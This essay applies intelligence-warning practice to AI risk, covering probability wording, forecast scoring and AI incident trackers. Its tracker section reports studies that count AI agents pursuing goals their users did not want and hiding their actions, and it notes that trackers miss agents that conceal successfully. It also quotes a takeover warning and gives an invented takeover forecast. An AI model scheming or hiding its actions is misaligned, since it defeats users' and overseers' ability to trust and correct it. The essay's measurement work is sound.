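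US intelligence did not expect India to test nuclear weapons as soon as it did in May 1998, although the new Indian government had promised during its election campaign to resume testing. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) summarises two official reviews, which said that analysts and their managers had paid too little attention to testing their assumptions. The CIA's inspector general partly blamed the pressure on analysts to be fast, brief and decisive. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the other review, recommended bringing in outside experts and teams of challengers whenever a major event, such as a change of government, made the old assumptions less reliable. His remedy keeps some people separate from the usual way of thinking, but only for a particular problem and a limited time, so it does not require a permanent office.

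### Davis's mixture

Davis accepted the main objection to his own preference, which is that an analyst who warns of an unlikely danger often has to cast doubt on conclusions that colleagues in the same office have already published. This is uncomfortable, and the analyst's next promotion may depend on those colleagues or their manager.

So he proposed leaving most strategic warning to the regular units and adding a smaller role for specialised offices, including the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, which still existed when he wrote. These offices would produce some warnings independently. They would also take in regular analysts temporarily, so that someone with a worrying idea could work on it away from the pressures of their usual unit. The officer would advise these analysts on methods, help them reach senior officials and lend credibility to their work.

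A specialist on a friendly government might suspect that its junior army officers would refuse to put down a revolt, while the rest of her unit considers the army loyal. Under Davis's scheme, she could spend several months with the warning officer testing that idea. She would bring her knowledge and contacts, and her manager could not take up that time with requests for news items.

The proposal depends on managers agreeing to release good people, which they are least likely to do during a crisis. To keep current work from displacing warning work, Davis says leaders must make clear that neither job should take resources from the other. This is a weak safeguard, given his own account of what happened to strategic warning in the 1990s. The temporary posting is the better part of the plan because it changes analysts' daily work.

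### Proctor's study

Proctor tried to bring firmer evidence to the dispute. He read manuals, articles and book chapters on warning and gave each important idea a short label, known as a code. He then interviewed eleven intelligence professionals, added notes from a workshop of about twenty-five people in May 2023, and coded both in the same way. He sorted the resulting 265 distinct codes into four broad themes, and stopped when new material no longer changed the categories. Researchers call this method grounded theory because they build the theory from the material they collect instead of starting with a hypothesis to test.

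The method suits a field where people cannot agree on what the terms mean. It shows how professionals think about warning, but it doesn't measure whose warnings came true. Proctor had been a senior analyst in the Defense Department's warning network, and many of his interviewees came from defence warning. He acknowledges that he could not be fully impartial and that another researcher might draw a different theory from the same material.

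From these themes he derived four functions of warning:

| Function | The work | The decisions it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Search widely for new, changing or neglected threats | Which threats deserve plans, money and closer attention |
| Transition | Follow one known threat over time, usually with indicators | When to start a plan, prevent the threat or reduce its cost |
| Dynamic | Supply detailed information during a fast-moving crisis | Where to send people and resources, and when to react |
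| Explicit | Put the danger clearly and persuasively to someone who can act | All of the above |

An organisation does not have to assign all four kinds of warning to one office or to every analyst. Proctor suggests that briefers could handle explicit warning and that watch centres are well suited to dynamic warning, as long as someone makes sure every function is covered. The case for separate staff is probably strongest for exploratory warning, because no crisis forces anyone to do it and it often requires an analyst to question what the organisation already believes.

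Although Proctor reaches a different conclusion about units, he thinks any individual analyst can do warning after learning to think about what is possible as well as what is most likely. His evidence is partly indirect, since it draws on Carol Dweck's psychological research into whether people believe they can develop their abilities. He also admits that analysts find it harder to challenge their own judgements.

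He argues that ordinary units are unlikely to do the whole job well, even if their analysts are capable of it. Their customers want the latest news, and their managers may reward analysts for how many items they publish. The unit also has an agreed position on most subjects, and people resist reopening it. Training one analyst to imagine surprises won't remove any of these pressures.

Proctor thinks a dedicated team would be more likely to consider unusual possibilities, but would face problems that even hybrid offices have. They get into fights over territory, and often need more authority and access to leaders than anyone will realistically give them. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy propose a small warning office in the White House, close to decision-makers, but Proctor doubts that it would escape these problems. He prefers some specialisation to none, and leaves open whether this should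 mean dedicated offices, hybrid offices or individual champions who can push other units to take warning seriously.

### Protecting the people who write estimates

Daily work can crowd out estimates as well as warnings, and the United States has also tried giving estimates a separate staff. From 1950, a Board of National Estimates oversaw the main joint judgements. William Colby, who became director of central intelligence in 1973, found the board half vacant and thought the system served him badly. According to Kojm, Colby dissolved the board and used its twelve positions for senior assistants, each responsible for a main issue and reporting directly to him. These were the first National Intelligence Officers, and in 1979 they became the National Intelligence Council.

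Colby's reform put the senior estimators closer to the person they served, but it did not shield ordinary analysts from the rush of daily work. In 2005 a commission reported on the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons. *Analysis* (2005), a chapter of its report, describes an Iraq analyst who faced so many demands for current items that he gave up long-term research and then stopped reading his daily intelligence reports. Instead, a junior colleague with no expertise in Iraq's weapons picked out whatever looked interesting in them. The commission called this case unusually dramatic, but managers and analysts across the agencies also complained that they had no time for research.

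The Iraq analyst was losing his expertise because of the pace of ordinary work. This is a serious problem for the "every analyst" doctrine, because its main argument is that ordinary analysts have the expertise.

The commission recommended a long-term research unit within the National Intelligence Council that would "wall off" its analysts from daily demands. At least half would be on loan from other agencies, typically for two years, or less if they came to finish a single project. These analysts would arrive knowing what policymakers cared about, which should keep the unit from studying interesting but useless subjects. They would return to their agencies with a deeper knowledge of their field. The arrangement resembles Davis's temporary home for warning analysts, although the commission's main aim was research.

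The commission was much more cautious about a single office for dissent. It feared that people whose only job was to disagree would lose credibility and develop their own biases. A permanent warning staff runs the same risk, as the "Russia hawks" did before Crimea. The commission preferred to assign different people to challenge judgements case by case. However, it also praised an existing CIA team that wrote deliberately speculative papers and had been especially valuable on Libya.

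Kojm provides some evidence from a different kind of separation. Before 2010, many National Intelligence Officers had to manage collection and other business as well as lead analysis. Clapper's new managers took over much of the non-analytic work. Between 2010 and 2014 the council doubled its total output with 6 per cent fewer staff, and produced about 50 per cent more National Intelligence Estimates a year than in 2010, even as demand for short papers grew rapidly. Kojm credits the reorganisation, along with more help from analysts at the agencies. He is describing his own time in charge, and a larger number of papers doesn't mean better judgements. But the figures suggest that an office can keep producing estimates despite heavy demand for quick answers if the people who write them have fewer other duties.

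### What the evidence supports

Nobody has run the two arrangements side by side, and their success rates are unknown. Even with those rates, we would learn little about the effect of how staff were organised, because the threats were so different. The Watch Committee faced one main adversary with a large and visible army, while analysts after 2011 had to follow terrorists, hackers and epidemics as well as armies.

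Davis complained that there was no scorecard, and without one it is especially hard to compare the two approaches. A useful scorecard would need to include the dangers that each kind of analyst caught, missed and wrongly announced, and how much time each warning left for action. The twice-yearly reviews that Gates ordered could have supplied some of this information.

The remaining evidence is case history and the opinions of practitioners, many of whom spent their careers on one side of the argument. The 1992 task force and Davis both ended up with a mixture of regular analysts and a smaller specialised staff, which is some evidence for combining the two, although Davis preferred regular units. But the later writers had read the earlier ones, and Proctor's sources included Davis's papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

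The best-supported claim is that the demand for current items takes time away from deeper work. The task force saw this in the watch centres, Davis saw it in the cuts of the 1990s, and the 2005 commission saw it in the case of an analyst who no longer read his own reports. The evidence for protecting some analysts' time is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a permanent warning office. An AI safety institute may be too small for such an office, but it could still take one specialist off the daily bulletin for six months and give that person direct access to the director.

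## How should a probability be worded so that readers understand it?

Even a specialist who has time to think and can speak directly to the director must say how likely a danger is in words they both understand the same way. US intelligence analysts discovered in 1951 that this is harder than it seems.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate which concluded that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the Board of National Estimates, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said he personally put the odds at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

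Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, what odds they had meant by it. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that this shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in the series, and the board might have been agreeing on wording for months without agreeing on what it meant.

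Some statements don't need a probability. In one of Kent's examples, an officer reports on aerial photographs of a new airfield. The length of its runway is close to plain fact. The officer's statement that the airfield is "almost certainly" military is a judgement about something the owners know and the officer doesn't. Perhaps nobody knows yet whether the owners will lengthen the runway, because they may not have decided. A document that only tracks events can mostly keep to statements like the one about the runway's length, but estimates and warnings can't.

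Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the odds that went with each phrase. They began with eleven phrases and found that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. Then they started again from the numbers and kept only five steps. Britain and the United States now use seven:

| Kent, 1964 | US Directive 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% |
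| | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Probable: 75%, give or take about 12 | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: 55–75% |
| Chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10 | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
| Probably not: 30%, give or take about 10 | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
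| Almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5 | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% |

The American scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued and has since amended. The British scale comes from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), and most of its boundaries are approximate. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) presents the scale as a way to make readers understand a judgement as the analyst intends and to make analysts decide what their judgement is.

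With either modern scale, the board members of 1951 would have discovered their disagreement before publishing, because the member who meant 80 per cent and the member who meant 20 could not have signed the same sentence.

The scales still have gaps, and they can hide a change in risk. The British one has no term for exactly 50 per cent, and Kent's has none for 15 per cent. The invented blackout forecast more than doubled, from 4 to 9 per cent, but it would have stayed at "almost certainly not" in Kent's table. On the American scale it would have moved from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely".

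Kent also wanted analysts to keep "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible, and whose odds nobody could estimate. If analysts hadn't overused the word on trivial matters, officials would know from "possible" alone that they should make contingency plans. His rule barred "distinct possibility" and "serious possibility", which suggest odds without giving any. The British scale breaks this rule with "realistic possibility", which looks like the same mistake, although PHIA at least attaches a number to it.

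Kent never got his table adopted. Some colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom he called the "poets", thought that a writer in such a speculative field could convey only a general sense. Kent admitted that they had one good argument: there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and those readers will miss a precise meaning however carefully it is worded.

### Likelihood and confidence

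Both governments make analysts separate the probability of an event from their confidence in that probability. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a fair coin. Most people would give heads a 50 per cent chance, with high confidence. Somebody who has never seen a particular bent coin land might also say 50 per cent, but with low confidence, because twenty tosses could easily move their estimate to 80 per cent.

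Under PHIA's system, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader could take "likely, with high confidence" to mean "very likely".

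A US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election shows how giving only a confidence level can confuse readers. The assessment included a seven-step probability scale, but as Friedman and colleagues point out, its key judgements used none of the scale's terms. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers cannot tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or the evidence was thinner.

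The distinction between probability and confidence affects what a reader should do. If confidence in a 9 per cent chance of a blackout is low, there is good reason to pay for more tests, because the figure might soon change to 2 or 30 per cent. If confidence is high, more tests are unlikely to change the figure, and the money would be better spent on the grid.

### What readers take the words to mean

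A scale works only if readers know it, and most of the evidence on this comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as more than 90 per cent, "likely" as more than 66, "unlikely" as less than 33 and "very unlikely" as less than 10.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois thirteen sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best guess at the probability the panel meant, along with the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the panel's table defining its probability terms, and two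 further groups saw a numerical range beside each term in the sentence itself.

Putting numbers in the text cut the share of volunteers' best guesses about a term's meaning that fell outside the official range from 53 to 41 per cent. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. The typical reading of "very unlikely" was 33 per cent without numbers and 17 per cent with them, although the official meaning is below 10 per cent. The figures for the negative terms probably exaggerate the problem, because some of the sentences said it was very unlikely that something would *not* happen, which made them hard to follow.

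*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the same main result from a similar survey in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses from that survey. In every sample, people read the panel's statements as closer to 50 per cent than intended, so they thought likely outcomes were less likely than the panel meant and unlikely outcomes more likely.

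The same thing happens with the terms used in intelligence reports. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people, mostly Australians, eight statements from US intelligence reports that used the terms in Directive 203. They measured how far each person's range for a term overlapped with the official one. For example, the directive defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 per cent. Someone who thinks it means 1 to 15 per cent scores about 53 per cent, because the two ranges share ten of the nineteen points they cover together.

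Average overlap was 32 per cent when people saw only the words and 66 per cent when the range followed in brackets. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less. Many readers may not have opened them, since Wintle and colleagues report that participants in the earlier international survey opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

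Participants in these experiments who saw "5–20%" on the screen could copy it, which made the task easier. They were also members of the public, and an official who reads intelligence every week may learn what range each term stands for. But Kent's board members wrote estimates professionally and still disagreed, and Wintle and colleagues cite research in which trained weather forecasters gave the same term different values in different contexts.

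Better definitions would help too. Budescu and other researchers asked Americans what the four climate terms meant in daily use and set new boundaries to match. When they applied these boundaries to answers from Britain and Australia, about 40 per cent of readings fell in the right range, compared with 26 per cent under the official definitions. The gain is useful, but most readings were still wrong. The easiest remedy is to print the numbers in the sentence every time, rather than in an appendix.

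An AI body has a further reason to do this, because its readers may come from climate policy, where "very unlikely" means less than 10 per cent, or from US intelligence, where it means 5 to 20 per cent. A forecast of 15 per cent is "very unlikely" only under the intelligence definition.

### How to score a probability

Numbers also make it possible to find out whether a forecaster is any good. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

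Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that one company will release a new model by June, and a 30 per cent chance that a regulator will delay another company's launch. If the first company releases its model by June, the first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the regulator doesn't delay the launch, the second scores (0.3 − 0)², or 0.09. The average is 0.065. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would score 0.25.

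A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The unit's fifteen analysts gave probabilities as numbers in internal drafts, but the finished reports expressed them only in words. Outside experts later recorded what had happened.

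The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the right side of even. The researchers broke the score into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Someone who knew only how often the events happened overall, and gave that figure every time, would score 0.240. The analysts improved on that by 0.182 because they could tell the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. They lost 0.016 through imperfect calibration, mostly because they were too cautious. To correct for this, the researchers changed forecasts of 75 per cent to 90, and forecasts of 25 per cent to 10. The analysts were more cautious on the subjects that mattered most to policymakers.

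These results are impressive, with some reservations. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague, or their outcomes too mixed, to mark clearly right or wrong. Another 16 per cent of the unit's straightforward forecasts never got a number because they used words such as "could" and "might". Including either group, on cautious assumptions, still left the average below 0.1. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, also warned against comparing the results with earlier studies of experts, because those experts had faced different questions.

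A forecaster can have a good Brier score despite a disastrous miss. If Betts's Foreign Office researcher, who missed both world wars, had put the chance of a world war at 1 per cent every year for 48 years, his score would have been about 0.04, which looks better than the Canadians'.

The scorecards that Davis found missing are still rare. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. The record for AI forecasts is also patchy. A forecast that an AI will "possibly" do something "soon" is too vague to score.

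### Do numbers suggest false precision?

PHIA prefers words to exact percentages because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent might look more precise than it is. Mark Lowenthal, an intelligence scholar quoted by Friedman and colleagues, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond "greater conviction".

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the finer distinctions carry any information. They used 888,328 forecasts about world politics that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range for the matching word, so that 62 per cent, for example, became the midpoint of "likely", and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

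| Wording | Number of steps | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 terms | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| "We judge", "we believe" | 2 | 31.4% | 562% |

Superforecasters were the best 2 per cent of participants each year. Their losses look very large partly because their errors were small to begin with, and partly because a few questions raised the averages. Their median loss on the three-step scale was about 55 per cent.

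The results are a strong argument against "we judge" and against substituting confidence levels for probabilities, but a weaker one against the seven-step scale, which reduced most forecasters' accuracy very little. However, the researchers assumed that readers take each word to mean the middle of its official range. The reader experiments show that they often don't, so the loss of accuracy in a real office is probably larger.

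Vague words leave a probability imprecise, because readers have to supply their own number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the phrase thought people would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

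This reply to the objection has limits. The tournament forecasts looked ahead 76 days on average, so they don't show that anyone can tell a 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over several years from a 15 per cent chance. For a question like that, a forecaster can give a wide range, such as 5 to 20 per cent, and explain why it is wide. Budescu similarly recommends that climate reports give a standard range with each probability word and let authors narrow it when the evidence is good enough.

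### How AI bodies describe risk

Over a hundred experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The experts described the overall path of AI as "deeply uncertain" (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*). One path they considered is that AI "could slow or plateau" by 2030, as summarised in the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. They also cautioned that expert views vary widely on how likely AI systems are to escape human control (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

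Kent would have accepted "could" for an important possibility whose odds nobody can estimate. It is also reasonable to say that estimates "vary widely", because a single word for a real disagreement among a hundred people would mislead readers. But "vary widely" could describe a range of 1 to 10 per cent or 1 to 90. Kent's colleagues gave a more useful answer when he asked them, because "between 20 and 80 per cent" shows how far apart they were. A panel can publish its members' figures in the same way without implying that they agree.

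AI companies often word their judgements as thresholds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that are not novel. Such a judgement helps the company choose safeguards, but by itself it does not give the probability that somebody will use the model to build a weapon, or show how sure the testers are that the model could help.

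According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Unlike many warnings about AI, this one has a time limit. But "high risk" is not a term on either government's scale, and it mixes probability with damage. One listener might take it to mean 70 per cent, while another might consider 5 per cent a high risk for something as damaging as a takeover.

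A version that forecasters could score might read as follows. The figure and the definition are invented and are not Christiano's.

> There is a 15 per cent chance (very unlikely, 5–20%) that by 30 November 2029 AI systems will control a national government or its armed forces and people will be unable to remove them. We have low confidence in this estimate because there are no past cases to learn from and the outcome depends on training methods that companies have not yet chosen.

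A 15 per cent probability is "very unlikely" on the American scale, but many people would also call it a high risk. Somebody who read only one of those phrases would probably not guess the other. How the event is defined matters as much as the number. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event as precisely as they can, because readers who picture different events will also disagree about the odds.

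### What a warning has to add

ODNI tells analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of a development. PHIA's Common Analytical Standards (2025) similarly ask for a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe, so that events can prove the judgement wrong. These rules are sensible for an estimate but not sufficient for an urgent warning.

A stated probability must come with a description of the consequences. A 9 per cent chance that a website goes down for an hour and a 9 per cent chance that a city loses power for a week fall in the same place on every probability scale. When the wording is vague, readers do adjust for severity, as Wintle and colleagues note, but not all in the same way. The sender should therefore state the damage separately and not adjust the probability to reflect it, since the official needs both to decide whether to act.

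It also needs a deadline for the decision, which is different from the period that the forecast covers. In the invented blackout case, the forecast runs for twelve months, but the company will release its model at nine the next morning. An official who sees only "within twelve months" could reasonably put the message aside until Monday. The tester's message might say:

> We estimate a 9 per cent chance that someone will use a public AI model to cause a blackout in the next twelve months. Our confidence is low because we have tested these models on a copy of only one network. A successful attack could leave two million people without power for several days. The company plans to release a model with a faulty safeguard at nine tomorrow morning, so tonight is your last chance to call and ask for a delay.

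The message avoids "very unlikely", although that is the correct American term for 9 per cent. Kent noted the problem with such terms in 1964, writing that a 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, but that an analyst who calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. He added that if analysts thought it "unlikely" that Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, they still saw about one chance in four that he would.

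Estimates and warnings can be separate documents with different wording, but they should give the same probability for the same event and period. If the tester's message gives 9 per cent, that week's estimate should too. Otherwise officials will suspect the warning staff of exaggerating to get attention.

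## What do AI incident and capability trackers record, and what do they miss?

Much of the public evidence for estimating an AI risk, or for judging whether it is growing, comes from two kinds of tracker. Incident trackers are databases of harms or near misses involving AI systems. Capability trackers repeatedly measure what AI models can do, so they can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it.

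### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive run by human editors. People submit news articles, court filings, company disclosures and other documents, and the editors group everything about one event under a single numbered entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm to somebody, and adequate evidence. To judge the cause, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An entry records an allegation that the editors have not necessarily confirmed.

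These rules leave out much that a warning analyst would want. Editors normally exclude forecasts, general criticism and errors that occur only in testing. If researchers show that a type of model is open to attack, the editors file the paper as an "issue" and record an incident only when somebody exploits the weakness. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors would record an incident if a worker cut the power to a dangerously moving robot, but usually not if the robot detected its own fault and shut down. In the invented power-grid case, neither the model's jump from six to twenty-two completed intrusions nor the faulty safeguard would get an incident number unless somebody used the model to do damage.

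By the end of July 2026 the numbering had reached 1618. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 148 entries added since the beginning of May. Atherton's earlier roundups covered 101 entries for August to October 2025 and 108 for November to January, which leaves 109 for February to April 2026. The latest figure is more than a third higher than that, partly because at least fifteen of the new entries concern Kosovo, where Atherton had found reports of faked election videos and then searched back through the local press. Without those fifteen, the increase over the previous quarter falls from 39 entries to 24. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching.

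The delay between an event and its entry can vary by years. The same batch includes a ransomware attack dated 1 July 2026 and a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Editors date each entry by the event where they can, so a late entry raises the total for a past year. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that totals for past years keep changing for this reason. The latest year on such a chart is usually the least complete, which makes it hard to tell whether things have recently got worse.

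### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs a much faster and looser tracker, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its entries come from a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. About 1,000 clusters of stories a day concern AI, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard is one in which it "could plausibly" do so. The process runs daily and covers events from one to four days earlier.

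In late October 2026, the public page of the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, listed about 18,600 incidents and hazards, more than eleven times the AIID's July total. The entries for 22 October help explain the gap. They include a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of US workers and a demonstration of a powerful humanoid robot, both labelled as hazards. Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres are listed as an AI incident, although AI was among the things damaged and did not cause the strikes. The AIID's editors would normally reject all three under its rules.

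The OECD's tracker lists newly discovered flaws in the programming language PHP twice, as an incident on 21 October and as a hazard the next day. The OECD acknowledges that articles published more than four days after an event are also likely to be listed separately.

The hazard label is of limited use as a warning, even though it concerns harm that has not happened yet, because "plausibly" has the same weakness as the overused "possible" that Sherman Kent complained about. The robot demonstration and the PHP flaws got the same label on the same day, although only the flaws made governments rush to patch their systems.

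### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

AIAAIC is an independent repository that compiles public reports of incidents and controversies. It covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so a dispute about a simple scoring formula can qualify, and its total is not comparable with the AIID's. *Why We Need to Know More*, a comparison of how databases document incidents, shows that AIAAIC recorded only the year of an event, while the AIID's fields included beginning and end dates. With only the year, readers cannot tell whether an entry was added a week or ten months after the event.

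MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort 1,600 AIID incidents by cause, type of risk and severity. This makes the archive easier to search for patterns. For example, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* found that about half of reported incidents involved systems for generating video, voice or images. But the tracker adds no incidents of its own and inherits the AIID's delays and blind spots, so the same trend in both counts as only one piece of evidence.

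Severity is the hardest thing to classify. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with AI research backgrounds independently used reports on ten incidents to rate the severity of ten kinds of harm in each. Their agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as they had agreed with each other. That is a low standard for severity, and the team had refined some of the model's instructions on the same ten incidents. A chart of "severe" AI incidents therefore needs wide error bars. An urgent warning would need a more careful judgement of the damage, probably from someone who knows the threatened system.

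### What a rising count can mean

The number of entries in a tracker depends on three quantities:

Entries = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose a tracker records ten harms from coding assistants one year and fifty the next. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen.

| | First year | Second year: wider use, more press | Second year: more dangerous product |
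|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harms per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Actual harms | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Entries | 10 | 50 | 50 |

In the middle column, each use has become half as risky, but more people suffer harm because use has grown so much. In the last column, each use has become five times as risky. The tracker's readers see only the bottom row, which is the same in both columns. To work out the risk per use, they would also need the number of uses and the share of harms that reach the tracker.

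Aviation deaths can be measured against the number of miles passengers travel, and the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall since 1970 on that basis. AI companies know how many sessions their own products handle, but the public trackers have no such figure for AI as a whole. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. They also expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English.

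The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a percentage of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. Using a percentage corrects for the growth in AI coverage, but it doesn't measure risk, because a month of stories about AI companies' share prices would lower it even if no model became safer.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, is a better attempt. The researchers collected more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI that people had posted on X, and looked for cases in which AI systems seemed to pursue goals that their users did not want, hide what they were doing, or both. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose by a factor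 of 1.7, so growing interest alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Wider use could explain it, because far more people may have been running AI agents in March than in October.

The centre's Loss of Control Observatory continues this work. Eastern Eye (2026) reported that the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, most of them posted by software developers. The observatory can count an incident only if someone notices the behaviour, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X. It therefore misses agents that successfully hide their actions, and agents that misbehave inside companies that forbid employees to post screenshots.

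The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly double its June total. The OECD's monitor lists news of the increase as one entry, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). An analyst who added the two trackers' totals together would therefore count the announcement as an extra incident, on top of those the observatory recorded.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also criticise news-based databases for being slow. Reports can take days, weeks or months to appear, and even the EU's legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents are two to fifteen days. An emergency team may need to know within hours or minutes, and searching public posts can be that fast. But speed helps only if someone is watching the results and knows whom to call, and the monthly totals do not show that anyone is.

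### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier AI, measures how long a task a model can complete. It first finds out how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, so that the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an even chance:

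Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H ÷ T)))

Here T is the time a person needs, H is the model's horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half.

AXRP's *47* (2026), a January podcast episode with the METR researcher David Rein, used the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This does not mean that the model worked for nearly five hours, or that anyone could rely on it for a five-hour job. If b were 0.4, an invented but plausible value, the model would succeed on 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and 28 per cent of tasks that need 24 hours of human work. It would reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 26 minutes or less. The 26-minute figure would matter most to someone who wants to delegate work, while the 28 per cent might matter more to someone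 worried about misuse, since an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

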